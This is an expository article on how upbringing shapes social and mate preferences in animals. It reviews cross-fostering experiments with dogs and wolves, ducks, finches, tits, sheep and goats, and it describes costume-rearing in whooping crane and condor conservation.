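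The two species differed more when someone tried to put them on their backs. Some experimenters coaxed the animal down and others used mild force. Five of the 44 attempts failed, all with wolves. Dogs stayed down for about the same time with either method, but wolves stayed down longer when coaxed. Wirobski and colleagues think that domestication made dogs more willing to defer to people, whereas wolves comply only when they trust the person and nobody restrains them. They cite an earlier experiment in which dogs spent more time than wolves with a person offering to pet them, but showed more signs of stress. So a dog that stays close to a person may be deferring to them as well as enjoying their company.

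Some of what looks like domestication may also come from daily life with people. *Life experience rather than domestication accounts for dogs' increased oxytocin release* measured oxytocin, a hormone associated with social bonding, in 10 wolves and 11 dogs that lived in packs, and then in pet dogs. The paper attributes the dogs' stronger hormonal response to how they had lived, not to their species.

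Early care does not make adult wolves as reliable as dogs. Woolpy and Ginsburg found that people had to reinforce their bond with wolves repeatedly, even wolves they had socialized as cubs. The Budapest wolves were never aggressive towards visitors, including strangers, at one or two years old. Yet Lenkei and colleagues did not use the Strange Situation with adult wolves, because it would have meant leaving a stranger alone with a wolf in a closed room.

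## Whom cross-fostered animals choose as mates, since 1965

The wolf experiments tested whom a hand-raised animal greets and follows, but not whom it would court. Lorenz thought the same early learning decided both for life. For songbirds, the evidence long consisted of little more than scattered reports of hand-raised birds that, like Sirocco and Walnut, courted people. To test the theory, researchers had to raise many birds with another species, wait for them to mature and then offer each a choice of mates.

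### Schutz's mallards

Friedrich Schutz, a German zoologist who worked with Lorenz, published the first large experiments of this kind in 1965. He raised mallards with other kinds of waterfowl and later watched which birds they paired with when many species were available. Drakes often courted the species they had grown up with. Most females, whatever their upbringing, paired with mallard drakes.

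The usual explanation is that the two sexes face different problems in recognizing their own species. A mallard drake has a conspicuous green head, so a female that responds to it without learning will choose correctly. She could hardly learn to recognize it from her father, since drakes don't help raise ducklings. Females of several duck species are brown and look alike, so a drake has to learn the finer differences from his mother.

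That difference between the sexes is not absolute. Brodsky, Ankney and Dennis (1989), in *Social experience influences preferences in black ducks and mallards*, raised females of one species with males of the other from hatching, and raised other birds with their own species. They then put each bird in a chamber with caged black ducks and mallards of the opposite sex. Males and females alike preferred the species they had grown up with, in 100 of 109 trials. The females had an advantage over ducklings that follow their mother, because they could watch their young male companions grow adult plumage. The test measured only which caged bird they favoured, whereas Schutz had watched birds form pairs.

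An animal may also accept a mate it would not choose if given a choice. *Sexual Imprinting in Ducks* (1980), a German research film, covers both ducks that paired without a choice and ducks in choice tests, and shows a drake that had imprinted on geese. Later experimenters who tried to undo a preference also had to distinguish accepting a mate from choosing one.

### Zebra finches with the wrong parents

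Klaus Immelmann, who studied animal behaviour at the University of Bielefeld, worked with finches. A duckling follows its mother soon after hatching, but a zebra finch hatches blind, stays in the nest for three weeks and never goes through a following stage. If a zebra finch also courted its foster species, sexual imprinting could not depend on following a parent. Zebra finches, which come from Australia, also breed all year in small cages and mature in three or four months. Bengalese finches, a domesticated Asian species, readily raise zebra finch young.

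Immelmann (1975), in *The Influence of Early Experience Upon the Development of Social Behavior*, describes moving eggs or hatchlings of one species into the nests of another. Once the young could look after themselves, he took them from their foster parents and kept each one alone until it matured. He then gave each male 12 half-hour tests with a choice between a female of each species. He used different females each time, and never the male's foster mother or foster sisters, so that a male could not choose a female because he recognised her. Immelmann counted courtship dances and copulations, and timed how long birds sat pressed together or preened each other.

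Immelmann tested 68 zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches and 17 Bengalese finches raised by zebra finches. Every male directed most or all of his courtship at females of the foster species, even though they mostly tried to avoid him. Females of his own species were usually eager, and some approached as soon as he entered the cage. When Immelmann used dummies instead of live birds, the males ignored those of their own species altogether.

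The zebra finch males had learned to prefer a kind of bird rather than an individual, as Lorenz had claimed. Domestication has made Bengalese finches vary widely in colour, yet the males preferred any Bengalese female to any zebra finch female. In filial imprinting, by contrast, Kent's chicks had learned to tell their own hen from another. Adult zebra finches do bond with individual mates, but Immelmann found that these bonds faded quickly once he separated the pair.

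Immelmann also tested which early experiences shape a bird's choice of mate. He raised 34 zebra finches in cages from which they could see pairs of their own species next door. These birds courted Bengalese finches just as strictly as the rest. The species of a bird's nestmates made no difference either. Immelmann concluded that the decisive factor was the bond a nestling forms with the parents that feed it.

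Immelmann also studied 21 zebra finch males that were each raised by a zebra finch and a Bengalese finch. Seventeen preferred their own species, three preferred Bengalese finches and one had no preference. The result did not depend on which parent was the zebra finch. He suspected an unlearned response to some of the species' calls, similar to the response of Spalding's chicks to a hen. This predisposition was too weak to override the effect of being raised by two Bengalese finches.

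### Nine broods with a female of his own species

Immelmann then tried to change the males' preferences by exposing them to their own species. He chose their own species because their unlearned preference for it should make that the easiest change to make.

He kept five of the males in aviaries with several zebra finch females and one Bengalese female each. All five paired with the Bengalese female, built nests and sat on eggs that never hatched, because the two species are only distantly related. For up to 16 months, they ignored the zebra finches or attacked them near the nest. He put nine other males with 15 to 50 zebra finches for three to 34 months, out of sight and hearing of any Bengalese finch. Afterwards the males preferred Bengalese females as strongly as before.

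Immelmann's severest test was to shut each of 14 males in a soundproof chamber with one zebra finch female. Most eventually accepted her, and the pairs raised young. Immelmann could not distinguish these fathers' care of their young from that of males raised by their own species. After up to 46 months and up to nine broods, he offered them the choice between species again, and they still preferred Bengalese finches. Wild zebra finches do not normally live that long, so he called the preference absolutely irreversible.

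He concluded that mate preference became fixed at about 40 days of age. He had taken 14 foster-raised males that had never courted and put them with other zebra finches at ages that varied from male to male. The seven that joined at 40 days or later all preferred Bengalese finches. Of the seven that joined earlier, two courted only their own species and five courted both. To study the start of the sensitive period, he left zebra finches with their own parents at first and later moved them to Bengalese nests. Males moved before day 15 courted Bengalese females, males moved after day 20 courted zebra finches, and those moved in between varied. Since a nestling's eyes are not fully open until about day 10, some males had learned their preference within days of being able to see properly.

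### A choice test that changed the choice

The males that stayed paired for a long time had all taken a choice test before they went to live with zebra finches, and had courted Bengalese females in it. Immelmann had wondered whether this first courtship fixed the preference. Seven males that joined zebra finches at 40 days or later kept the preference without having courted a Bengalese female beforehand, which seemed to show that it did not. But stays in that experiment lasted from 7 to 122 days, and zebra finches do not start courting until they are about 60 days old, so some of those males may have left without courting a zebra finch.

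In 1991 two groups, one including Immelmann and the other consisting of the Dutch researchers Kruijt and Meeuwissen, reported that males' preference for their foster species could change. They isolated foster-raised males at 40 days and housed them as adults with a zebra finch female for several months, and some of the males came to prefer zebra finches. Two 20-minute sessions with a female of each species, just after isolation, often prevented this change, and more than half of the males that had these sessions still preferred Bengalese finches after months with the zebra finch. All of them had mainly courted the Bengalese female in those sessions. Immelmann's early choice tests had therefore probably helped to fix the preferences he was measuring.

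Both groups proposed that sexual imprinting has two stages. In the first, acquisition, the young bird learns what its parents look like. In the second, consolidation, its first courtship either confirms a preference for that appearance or allows another preference to replace it. Their experiments left room for doubt because the males had spent far longer with the zebra finch female than with the Bengalese one. Bischof and Clayton (1991), in *Stabilization of Sexual Preferences by Sexual Experience in Male Zebra Finches*, therefore gave every male a week with each female and varied only the order.

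A male zebra finch raised by Bengalese finches until he is 40 days old acquires a preference for birds that look like them. He then lives alone and courts no one until he is 100 days old, when experimenters put a female in with him. If she is a Bengalese finch, courting her consolidates his preference, and meeting a zebra finch female ten days later changes little. If he meets the zebra finch first, his preference is not yet consolidated when he starts to court her, and he could end up preferring either species.

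After another week alone, each male took three tests with unfamiliar females. Bischof and Clayton gave him a preference score like the chicks', based on the share of his song phrases that he sang to the zebra finch. A score of 0 means he sang only to the Bengalese finch, and 1 means he sang only to the zebra finch.

| Raised by | First female | Second female | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengalese finches | Bengalese finch | Zebra finch | 0.15 |
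| Bengalese finches | Zebra finch | Bengalese finch | 0.48 |
| Zebra finches | Bengalese finch | Zebra finch | 0.96 |
| Zebra finches | Zebra finch | Bengalese finch | 1.00 |

The 0.48 is misleading as a description of individual birds, because four of the ten males in that group preferred zebra finches, four preferred Bengalese finches and two had no clear preference.

A preference for the foster species can therefore sometimes be reversed. Ten males raised by Bengalese finches spent a week with a zebra finch and then a week with a Bengalese female. Four ended up preferring zebra finches, a result Immelmann had failed to get with nearly four years and nine broods, but another four kept their foster preference. The same week with a zebra finch made little difference to males that had already courted a Bengalese female.

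The last two rows of the table show that first courtship does not shift preferences equally in both directions. Males raised by their own species preferred it even when the first female they met was a Bengalese finch, so the unlearned preference for their own kind seems to make the acquired one harder to shift. Their preference can still move a little towards Bengalese finches, which Immelmann had thought impossible. The Dutch biologist Carel ten Cate and his colleagues had housed normally raised zebra finches with Bengalese finches between 30 and 60 days of age. The more the Bengalese finches sat pressed against a young male or were aggressive to him, the more likely he was to prefer their species later.

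Bischof and Clayton watched a further 11 males to find out why birds with the same history had such different preferences. They found one influence at each stage. Within a brood, males that begged more from their Bengalese foster parents, and got more food from them, preferred Bengalese finches more strongly. This fits Immelmann's view that feeding matters. The more a male sang to the zebra finch during his first week with her, the more he preferred zebra finches later. His behaviour with the Bengalese female in the second week did not predict his choice.

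Bischof and Clayton thought that sixty days of isolation, which a finch would not normally experience, might have exaggerated the effect of one meeting, but they did not think it had created the second stage. A young male in a flock would have many meetings, and his preference might settle through all of them together.

### Females

Experimenters tested far fewer females than males, because a female finch does little that observers can count until she invites a male to mate. Immelmann tested only eight, offering each a male of her own species and a male of the foster species. At first the females greeted the foster-species male almost exclusively, but they turned to the male of their own species once he began to call or dance. Over all the tests, five spent more time with the foster species, two with their own, and one had no preference. The two that preferred their own species had never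 seen a male of it before.

These results mix the female's preference with the male's efforts to attract her. Oetting and Bischof, in *Sexual Imprinting in Female Zebra Finches*, dealt with this by putting the males behind one-way mirrors, so that the female could see them but they could not see her. They raised 31 females with Bengalese foster parents. At 100 days old, each female spent either an hour with one male or an hour with a male of each species, a few days apart. They scored each female by where she sat and which way she faced, from 0 for Bengalese finches only to 1 for zebra finches only.

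Females that had met only a Bengalese male had a median score of 0.29, and a week with a zebra finch five months later did not change it. Those that had met both kinds of male had medians of 0.50 and 0.59, depending on the order, but the difference was not significant. So one meeting was not enough to consolidate a female's preference, although it was for males, and the second meeting still had an effect. Oetting and Bischof suggest that females may need more information than a male's looks, such as whether he has a nest, before committing. One of the two researchers made all the observations and knew the design, so the scoring was not always blind.

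After four months alone, all nine surviving females that had met the zebra finch first scored lower, meaning their preference had shifted back towards the species that raised them. Most scored higher again after they next spent time with a male. These females seem to have kept the older preference alongside the newer one, like the chicks that returned to their first object after a period alone.

### Great tits in blue tit nests

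Slagsvold, Hansen and colleagues (2002), in *Mate choice and imprinting in birds studied by cross-fostering in the wild*, examined how far wild birds learn their mating preferences, which theories of sexual selection usually assume are inherited. Between 1998 and 2000 they swapped eggs among the nests of small songbirds in woods in southern Norway, then looked for the survivors the following year. Unlike the finches, these birds grew up, dispersed and met possible mates without anyone isolating them.

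Of 155 great tits raised by blue tits, 12 per cent turned up the next year, compared with 13 per cent of normally raised great tits. But only three of the 11 whose pairing Slagsvold and colleagues could follow found a mate, compared with 19 of 20 controls. All 17 blue tits raised by other tit species found a mate, as did 18 of 19 pied flycatchers raised by tits. Fostering seems not to have affected whether flycatchers found a mate. The blue tits' success is harder to interpret, because the count would include any that paired with great tits.

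An earlier experiment on great tits suggests why so many stayed single. According to *Sexual imprinting and the origin of obligate brood parasitism in birds*, great tits raised by blue tits survived well in the nest, but kept company with blue tits and gave blue tit alarm calls, and resident females resembled blue tits in which caged intruders they attacked. Some of both sexes did not attract or accept a partner of their own species. The effect was strongest in birds that had grown up with blue tit siblings, whereas Immelmann found that siblings made no difference to his finches. That may be because tits learn alarm calls and choice of company from nestmates as well as parents, or because isolation removed the finches from their siblings at the age when siblings matter most, a possibility Bischof and Clayton raised about their own birds.

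Great tits may reject a cross-fostered great tit because of how it behaves rather than whom it prefers. The laboratory tests avoided this problem by counting the male's courtship whether or not the female responded. The wild birds show that a misdirected preference can reduce an animal's chances of breeding, a difficulty also met by people who raised whooping cranes with another species of crane.

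### Lambs with goat mothers and kids with sheep mothers

Until the 1990s it was unclear whether mammals similarly learned from their mothers which mates to prefer. Keith Kendrick, a neuroscientist in Cambridge, began a large experiment in 1992 with John Skinner of the University of Pretoria. Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys* reports that goats fostered 21 newborn lambs and sheep fostered 18 newborn kids. Ewes and nanny goats form strong bonds with particular young, which makes them better stand-ins for human mothers than animals that rear large litters.

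Kendrick and Skinner's fostered lambs and kids lived in mixed groups with adults and young of both species. This avoided the confound in Sirocco's case, since a lack of contact with sheep could not explain why a ram courted goats. Some fostered animals had a sibling of their own species in the family, and others had one of the foster mother's species. Normally raised sheep and goats in the same groups served as controls.

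The cross-fostered lambs and kids took on only some of the habits of their foster species. Goats play and groom themselves much more than sheep do. Kendrick (2002), in *Is having a good parent more important than having good genes?*, reports that lambs raised by goats played and groomed more than lambs usually do, and kids raised by sheep did so less than other kids. *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001), which gives the full results, found no difference between sons and daughters in this. Aggression, browsing on shrubs, climbing and calls did not change. If species identity were a single trait set by upbringing, these behaviours should have changed together. In great tits, by contrast, alarm calls did follow the foster parents, so the habits an animal takes from its foster species vary from one species to another.

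Once the animals matured, Kendrick gave them daily choices between tethered sheep and goats of both sexes. The males almost always chose to socialise and mate with their foster mother's species. They occasionally mated with their own species, especially when they had no alternative, so they could still recognise their own kind as mates. The females' preferences shifted less. Kendrick said in his lecture that they chose equally between the two species, while the 2001 paper reports a significant preference for the foster species, though weaker than the males'. The controls had also lived with both species since birth but chose only their own, so the mother mattered more than the presence of the other species, and siblings made no difference.

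Tests with photographs of faces gave the same results. Goats raised by sheep preferred sheep faces, and sheep raised by goats preferred goat faces. These preferences could not have been responses to how a live ewe or goat treated the animal, which was one objection to the tests with tethered animals.

Kendrick then put the animals in flocks of only their own species and tested them every year, for three years according to the 2001 paper and *Discover*, or four according to Kendrick's lecture. The males' preferences hardly changed. Within one or two years the females would mate only with their own species, though they kept some social interest in females of the species that raised them. Kendrick, Hinton and colleagues (1998), in *Mothers determine sexual preferences*, had called the mother's effect on daughters "totally reversible". That is true of mating, but the later results show that the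 daughters' social preferences did not fully reverse.

According to the same 1998 paper, the bond with the mother may irreversibly determine a son's preferences. But Kendrick's males took their first choice tests, and courted the foster species, before they went to live with their own. If mammals consolidate a preference at first courtship, as zebra finches do, those tests may have fixed the males' preference. The yearly retests also exposed them to the foster species again. Moving some males to their own species before they had ever courted would show how much of the lasting preference comes from the mother and how much from first sexual experience.

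Nobody knows why sons and daughters differ. Kendrick found no sign that mothers treated them differently. Castrating males within two days of birth slightly reduced their social preference for the foster species, but after a short course of testosterone their mating preferences matched those of intact males. This makes adult testosterone an unlikely cause, and Kendrick thinks hormones acting on the male brain before or soon after birth are more likely. He has also suggested that females stay flexible because they form more kinds of bonds, with mates, other females and their young.

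### An earlier experiment in California

Price and Tomlinson, at the University of California, Davis, had already reversed the preferences of male sheep and goats (*Species affinities in domestic sheep and goats*, 1979). They took 27 male lambs and 27 male kids from their mothers at birth, before the newborns could suckle. They paired 15 of the lambs with 15 of the kids and, as controls, paired the rest with their own species. Each pair lived in a closed pen where it could not see or touch other animals, and fed on milk substitute from rubber teats.

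At about eight months old, each animal went alone into a field with a pen of six rams and a pen of six male goats. Price and Tomlinson timed how long it stayed within a metre of each pen. Of the 51 animals, 49 spent more than three-quarters of their time near the pens at just one of them. Lambs raised with kids went to the goats about as much as goats raised with goats did, and kids raised with lambs behaved like normal sheep. So a lamb can acquire a preference for another species from a companion of its own age, without any mother.

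When they let some pairs into the field together, the partners stayed within three metres of each other for 90 per cent of the time and spent half as long with the herds. In seven of the nine pairs, the partners had preferred different kinds of herd when alone, but their attachment to each other outweighed those preferences and they moved together.

Price and Tomlinson then kept all the animals in one mixed group for five weeks, and afterwards in separate pastures with their own species. When they retested the animals after 34 to 90 days in the separate pastures, the fostered animals no longer differed from the controls. The change was more complete in goats that had spent at least 57 days with other goats, and the sheep showed a similar but weaker trend. Price and Tomlinson concluded that 60 to 90 days with their own species were enough for this change.

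The behaviour of the goats in the pen may explain some of the sheep's choices. When a new animal arrived, the goats called, paced and reared up on the fence, while the rams mostly ignored it. In the first tests, three of the 11 control sheep clearly preferred the goats, although they had never met one. But the controls went through the same procedure, so the goats' behaviour cannot explain why the fostered animals changed.

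Kendrick's males kept their preference for at least three years, whereas the Californian males lost theirs within about three months. This may be partly because the two teams measured different things. Price and Tomlinson measured a social preference by offering males the company of other males, while Kendrick's males chose females and mated with them. Another difference is that only Kendrick's males had a foster mother. Evidence from finches suggests that this matters, since the nestlings that begged and got most food from their foster parents kept the strongest preference for that species. But the Californian lambs and kids had also never courted the foster species before they joined their own, so neither experiment can separate the effect of having a foster mother from the effect of early courtship.

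## Rearing cranes and condors without human imprinting, since 1975

By 1944 only 21 whooping cranes were left, after decades of shooting and the loss of the prairie marshes where they nested. Conservationists needed nearly every survivor to breed, so they could not risk a crane courting the wrong species.

### Tex

Tex, a female whooping crane, hatched at San Antonio Zoo in 1967, and keepers raised her by hand because she was in poor health. According to Journey North's *Dancing With the Cranes*, she met no other whooping crane until she was nearly grown, when she moved to Patuxent, a US government research centre in Maryland that bred cranes. By then she had imprinted on people. Her genes were valuable because the only line of descendants from her parents, Crip and Rosie, that survives today runs through her.

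George Archibald of the International Crane Foundation acted as a mate to Tex, a whooping crane. He told WBEZ's *The Man Who Bonded With A Whooping Crane* that Tex "ignored cranes but loved me", and that he danced with her most springs from 1976 to 1982, as courting cranes do. In the breeding season he worked for hours in a small shack on her territory to strengthen their bond, so that she would be ready to produce an egg. The foundation's staff inseminated her with semen from Patuxent. The International Crane Foundation's *Honoring Gee Whiz a Father of Whooping Crane Conservation* reports that it took seven years to get one live chick, Gee Whiz, who hatched from an underweight egg in June 1982. Three weeks later raccoons broke into the pens and killed Tex (Erickson, 2021).

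Tex's case was extreme, but other captive cranes had similar problems. *Population Recovery of the Whooping Crane with Emphasis on Reintroduction Efforts* (Ellis, Lewis and colleagues, 1992) lists chicks that imprinted sexually on their caretakers among the early difficulties at Patuxent. Staff inseminated badly imprinted females three times a week during the laying season. The *Whooping Crane Recovery Plan* (2006), written jointly by the Canadian and US wildlife services, gives results for all inseminated birds at Patuxent, imprinted or not. Between 1975 and 2005, 68 per cent of their eggs were fertile, against 64 per cent for pairs that mated naturally from 1991. In captivity, then, imprinting on people added to the staff's work more than it reduced fertility, but in the wild, without artificial insemination, it would reduce fertility too.

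Gee Whiz also needed a lot of human care as a chick, yet he grew up to threaten everyone who came near him, including Archibald. He shared a pen with a female whooping crane, Oobleck, and became the patriarch of a family of 178. So early handling by people does not always produce a bird like Tex. One possible reason is that the foundation was by then raising chicks where they could see other cranes.

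### Whooping cranes with sandhill parents

In 1975 biologists put whooping crane eggs in the nests of wild sandhill cranes, a smaller and much more common species, at Grays Lake National Wildlife Refuge in Idaho, which kept people out of the chicks' upbringing. The only surviving wild flock of whooping cranes nested in Wood Buffalo National Park in Canada and wintered in Texas, where one disaster could have destroyed it. The biologists hoped to start a second flock that would migrate with its foster parents between Idaho and New Mexico. The Canadian birds could spare the eggs because a pair usually lays two and rarely raises both chicks.

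By 1988 the biologists had moved 289 eggs, 216 from Canada and 73 from Patuxent. According to the recovery plan, 210 hatched (Ellis and colleagues count 209) and 84 chicks survived until they could fly. Bad weather and coyotes killed many of the others. The fostered chicks accepted the sandhill cranes as parents, ate what they ate and followed them on migration, and in later years repeated the journey by themselves.

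Whooping cranes in Canada start laying in their fourth year on average, but by autumn 1992 the fostered females, aged 4 to 12, had gone through a combined 34 nesting seasons without pairing. Many spent the summer far from the males' territories, so they might not have met any males. To test this, researchers moved 20 whooping cranes from isolated summer sites and released them near males at Grays Lake between 1986 and 1990. Some males and females spent two to four months together, but no lasting pair formed, and the females hardly responded to the males.

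Fostered males responded to females of their own species. In 1989 researchers put a six-year-old female from Patuxent in a pen on one male's territory. They released her a week later, and the two called in unison and mated but did not nest. When he moulted and could not fly, she left him for another male and stayed with him for more than four months. In October the second male set off on migration five times, but each time she could not keep up and he came back with her, until he finally left alone. Her years in pens had probably left her too weak for long flights.

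A small experiment at the International Crane Foundation also suggested that females were more affected than males. Four sandhill cranes raised by cranes of three other species later preferred the company of their foster species, and the preference was stronger in the two females than in the two males. Four birds are too few to establish a difference between the sexes. If the difference is real, it is the opposite of the pattern in Schutz's mallards and Kendrick's sheep and goats, in which males were more strongly affected. The usual explanation for the mallards, the drake's conspicuous plumage, would not apply to cranes, because the sexes look alike.

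None of this shows that the fostered females wanted sandhill mates. The only mixed pair the recovery plan describes, a male whooping crane and a female sandhill, produced a hybrid chick in 1992. The females' behaviour fits a failure to recognise males of their own species as mates. Imprinting on the foster parents is the most likely cause, but nobody reared a comparison group of whooping cranes with their own species in the same valley.

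The project also ended for reasons other than imprinting. Deseret News' *Drought brings end to crane egg move* (1989) reported that four years of drought had persuaded biologists that any more eggs sent there would be wasted. Many birds that fledged died from hitting power lines and fences or from avian tuberculosis, and the flock never exceeded 33. Edward Garton of the University of Idaho modelled a flock whose females bred as often as those in Canada and whose first-year birds survived as well as those there. Even then, 30 new eggs a year would produce only six nesting pairs after 50 years. A flock with normal courtship would therefore probably have failed too, at least with the number of eggs available each year.

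In 1989 the recovery team recommended ending the cross-fostering. The remaining males still built nests, sat on sandhill eggs and helped neighbouring sandhill pairs to raise chicks, so in 1993 and 1994 researchers gave the fostered adults whooping crane chicks to adopt. The adults seemed to bond with the chicks in captivity, but left them after release. The last fostered bird disappeared on migration in 2002, at the age of 19.

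### Costumes, puppets and live models

The Grays Lake experiment suggested that sandhill cranes were poor substitutes for whooping crane parents, and the case of Tex, a whooping crane raised by people, had shown the same for humans. There were too few captive whooping cranes to raise every chick, so in the 1980s biologists, including Robert Horwich, who worked with sandhill cranes, developed a way for people to raise chicks without the chicks learning what people look like.

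In costume-rearing, the caretaker wears a loose garment that hides the face and body shape. The caretaker does not speak, and may play recorded crane calls. The caretaker teaches a newly hatched chick what food is by pecking with a puppet shaped like a crane's head, as a photograph in *Significant milestone whooping crane recovery* (2019) shows. Patuxent also used a stuffed crane's head, and a stuffed crane for the chick to shelter under. Live cranes in the next pen, which the chick can see and hear but not touch, give it a model of its own species. The International Crane Foundation let its chicks see undisguised people only when something unpleasant was happening, so that the chicks stayed wary of people. It later moved the work to a secluded part of its land because chicks could hear staff near the offices.

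The puppet gives the crane chick a head to approach, because heads attract inexperienced domestic chicks. The costume stops the chick from learning a human face and shape. Live cranes are included for sexual imprinting, which takes longer, since a chick that saw only a costume might direct its courtship at costumes as an adult.

Young sandhill cranes raised in this way survived well after release in Wisconsin, Michigan and Mississippi, and many paired with wild cranes. Biologists had earlier released 14 conventionally hand-reared sandhill cranes near Lake Okeechobee in Florida. None joined the wild flock, and all were dead within months. According to *Population recovery techniques in North America using captive-reared cranes*, the only parent-reared crane in that release survived for three years. But the biologists had released the 14 abruptly, and even parent-reared cranes do badly without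 time to get used to a site. The recommended minimum for birds from elsewhere is about a month. The change from ordinary hand-rearing to costumes therefore came with a change in release methods, and both may have contributed to the better survival.

Costumed caretakers cannot show cranes where to spend the winter. In one experiment, biologists placed 34 eggs of a migratory subspecies of sandhill crane in the nests of sandhill cranes that live in Florida all year. Five of the young survived until they left their foster parents. The biologists also released 27 captive-reared birds of the migratory subspecies, of which 18 survived at least one spring migration season. None of the birds migrated, so the researchers concluded that cranes learn to migrate from their parents.

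That suited a new flock in central Florida, begun in 1993, because its founders did not want it to migrate. A migratory flock needed a guide, and in 1997 Kent Clegg used an ultralight, a very small, slow aeroplane, to lead eight sandhill and four whooping cranes from Idaho to New Mexico. They covered 1,140 km in nine days. Predators killed two of the whooping cranes that winter, and the other two flew north in spring.

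In 2001 the Whooping Crane Eastern Partnership, a group of agencies and charities, began using aircraft to lead young whooping cranes from Wisconsin to Florida. Patuxent staff raised the chicks in costume and sent them to Wisconsin, where they learned to fly behind the aircraft. The method relied on the tendency to follow that Lorenz had seen in goslings, but directed it at a machine. Five of the first year's birds returned to Wisconsin unaided and went back to western Florida the next winter.

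### Pairs without chicks

The later flocks did what the Grays Lake females had not done.

| Flock | Who raised the birds | Number of birds | Pairing with other whooping cranes | Young fledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grays Lake, eggs moved 1975–1988 | Wild sandhill cranes | 84 fledged | No lasting pairs | None |
| Florida, from 1993 | Captive cranes or caretakers | 289 released by early 2006 | 41 pairs laid eggs, 1999–2005 | 4 by 2005 |
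| Eastern, from 2001 | Mostly costumed caretakers | Nearly 250 released by 2015 | 27 pairs in 2015 | 10 by 2015 |

The Florida count of 41 pairs probably includes some pairs more than once, since only eight nested in 2005. Even so, captive-reared birds in both flocks courted and mated with their own species, so the method succeeded in its aim of preventing another case like Tex. *The Eastern Migratory Population of Whooping Cranes* (Fasbender, Staller and colleagues, 2015) describes the eastern flock's rates of pairing, nesting and fertility as generally high.

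Survival was moderate. Of the nearly 250 cranes released in the east over 15 years, 93 were alive in 2015, and 59 of Florida's 289 were alive in early 2006. Raising chicks was the larger problem. By 2015 the eastern cranes had made 197 nests and hatched at least 63 chicks. Fasbender and colleagues at the US Fish and Wildlife Service counted seven that fledged, and a question-and-answer document the agency published later that year put the number at ten (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service 2015). The higher count works out to about five fledged young for every 100 nests. In Canada between 2001 and 2005, about 44 young reached Texas for every 100 pairs that nested, though many of those pairs were older and more experienced.

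Black flies explain part of the gap. They swarm and bite around Necedah National Wildlife Refuge, the main release site in Wisconsin, and in years with many flies the cranes abandoned their nests at almost the same time. When biologists treated nearby rivers with a bacterial agent that kills the flies, fewer pairs seemed to abandon their nests and more eggs hatched. But the chicks died before they could fly, so something besides the flies was killing them.

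Fasbender and colleagues suspected the birds' upbringing and listed skills that a captive crane might lack, including responding to predators, tolerating biting insects, choosing a nest site, finding food, and guarding eggs and chicks. A costumed person can teach a chick to peck but not to drive a fox away from a nest, and a chick in a pen would have no reason to learn this. In Florida, bobcats seemed to kill mostly birds that did not roost properly or that used places with heavy cover. Caretakers in Wisconsin had tried to teach roosting by giving chicks pens with ponds and encouraging them to spend the night in the water.

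Costume-rearing can keep a crane from preferring people as mates without teaching it what its parents would have taught it. The evidence that these cranes lack skills is weaker than the evidence on pairing, because nobody had isolated any one missing skill as the cause of the chicks' deaths. Poor habitat would have the same effect, as would genes if captive breeding had favoured birds that do well in pens. Two chicks that fledged in the wild before 2015, both descended from captive birds, had gone on to nest successfully. This favours upbringing over genes, but only slightly, because there were two birds and their parents had already shown they could raise young.

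### The last flight behind an aircraft

Fasbender and colleagues ranked methods of rearing and releasing cranes by how artificial they were, and put the ultralight method last. By then 181 cranes had gone through it, and it cost more than the other methods without yielding much better results. They preferred "direct autumn release", in which costumed caretakers raise the chicks but release them among older cranes that know the route. Parent-rearing, in which captive whooping cranes raise the chick and it never sees a costume, ranked higher still.

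This was a precaution, not the result of a comparison. Parent-rearing was still "in development" for the eastern flock at the time. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service admitted that nobody knew how or when wild whooping cranes learn important skills, which makes those skills hard to teach. Earlier releases gave mixed evidence. Two-thirds of the parent-reared Mississippi sandhill cranes released from 1981 to 1989 lived at least a year, and at least 13 captive-reared birds had paired or bred in the wild by about 1991. But the Florida whooping cranes raised hardly any young, and some of the centres that supplied them also used parent-rearing.

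Operation Migration, the charity that flew the aircraft, started a petition to keep using them, according to WPR's *Whooping Crane Group Petitions To Continue Using Ultralight Aircraft*. The Service itself credited the flights with much of the success in returning cranes to the east. On 22 January 2016 the Whooping Crane Eastern Partnership (2016) announced that the aircraft-led migration under way would be the last, and that a large share of the chicks it released in future would be parent-reared. From that year, eggs for the flock were to come from nests in Wisconsin instead of the captive centres.

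The aim was to save a flock that the partnership's own models had predicted would be shrinking or extinct within 75 years. Some birds released before the change have done better with age. A daughter of Gee Whiz laid only infertile eggs for several years, but she and her mate then raised chicks to fledging in 2018 and 2019. Wild cranes also become better parents with experience, so the early figures may have understated how well costume-reared birds could eventually raise chicks.

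The Florida flock did not last long enough to show such an improvement. Managers stopped adding birds in 2008, and by August 2016 only about 14 remained, according to the International Crane Foundation's *Crane Conservation Strategy* (2024). The whole species had grown to more than 800 birds by the time Gee Whiz died.

### Condors that came too close

The California condor, a vulture with a wingspan of nearly three metres, came even closer to extinction in the wild. In 1987 biologists captured the last free bird so that all the survivors could breed in captivity. A condor pair normally lays one egg but will often lay another if keepers take the first, so keepers soon had more chicks than the adults could raise. They stayed out of sight and fed the extra chicks with a glove puppet shaped like an adult condor's head.

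Condor releases began in 1992. Some of the young birds perched on power poles, landed on buildings and let people come close, although keepers had taken care to hide from them. Rearing chicks with puppets can keep them from seeing people as parents without teaching them to avoid people. Condors are also curious, sociable scavengers. In the wild, a young condor spends many months with its parents and then feeds among older birds, but the first puppet-reared groups had no experienced condors of their own species to copy.

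Keepers responded by housing young birds with an adult condor, or mentor, before release, and by leaving more chicks with captive condor parents. They also set up dummy power poles that gave a mild shock and recaptured birds that kept approaching people. It is hard to tell how much any one of these changes helped, because keepers made them over the same years and released birds grow warier with age. Fasbender and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment on mentored young condors, by Utt, Harvey and others, as evidence that rearing methods affect behaviour in captive birds generally.

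As with the cranes, rearing by puppet did not stop released condors from mating with their own kind. In 2003 a pair in Arizona raised the first chick to fledge in the wild since the captures. Some early pairs in California fed their chicks bottle caps and broken glass, which killed several. This may be a parenting failure that older birds would have corrected, but wild vultures elsewhere also swallow rubbish, so the condors' upbringing may not be the cause. Survival is also an uncertain measure of how well rearing works, because the main cause of death among free condors is lead from ammunition in the carcasses they eat, which can kill even birds that behave normally.

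Zoos have since reduced their need for puppets by having adult condors raise two or three chicks at a time. The Los Angeles Zoo did this in 2024, when it hatched a record 17 chicks.

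## Human-raised apes returned to their own species, since 1977

In the 1960s Maurice Temerlin, a psychotherapist in Oklahoma, and his wife Jane, a social worker, began raising a chimpanzee called Lucy as their daughter, partly to find out how human she could become. When she was about 13, they took her to Africa to live with other chimpanzees.

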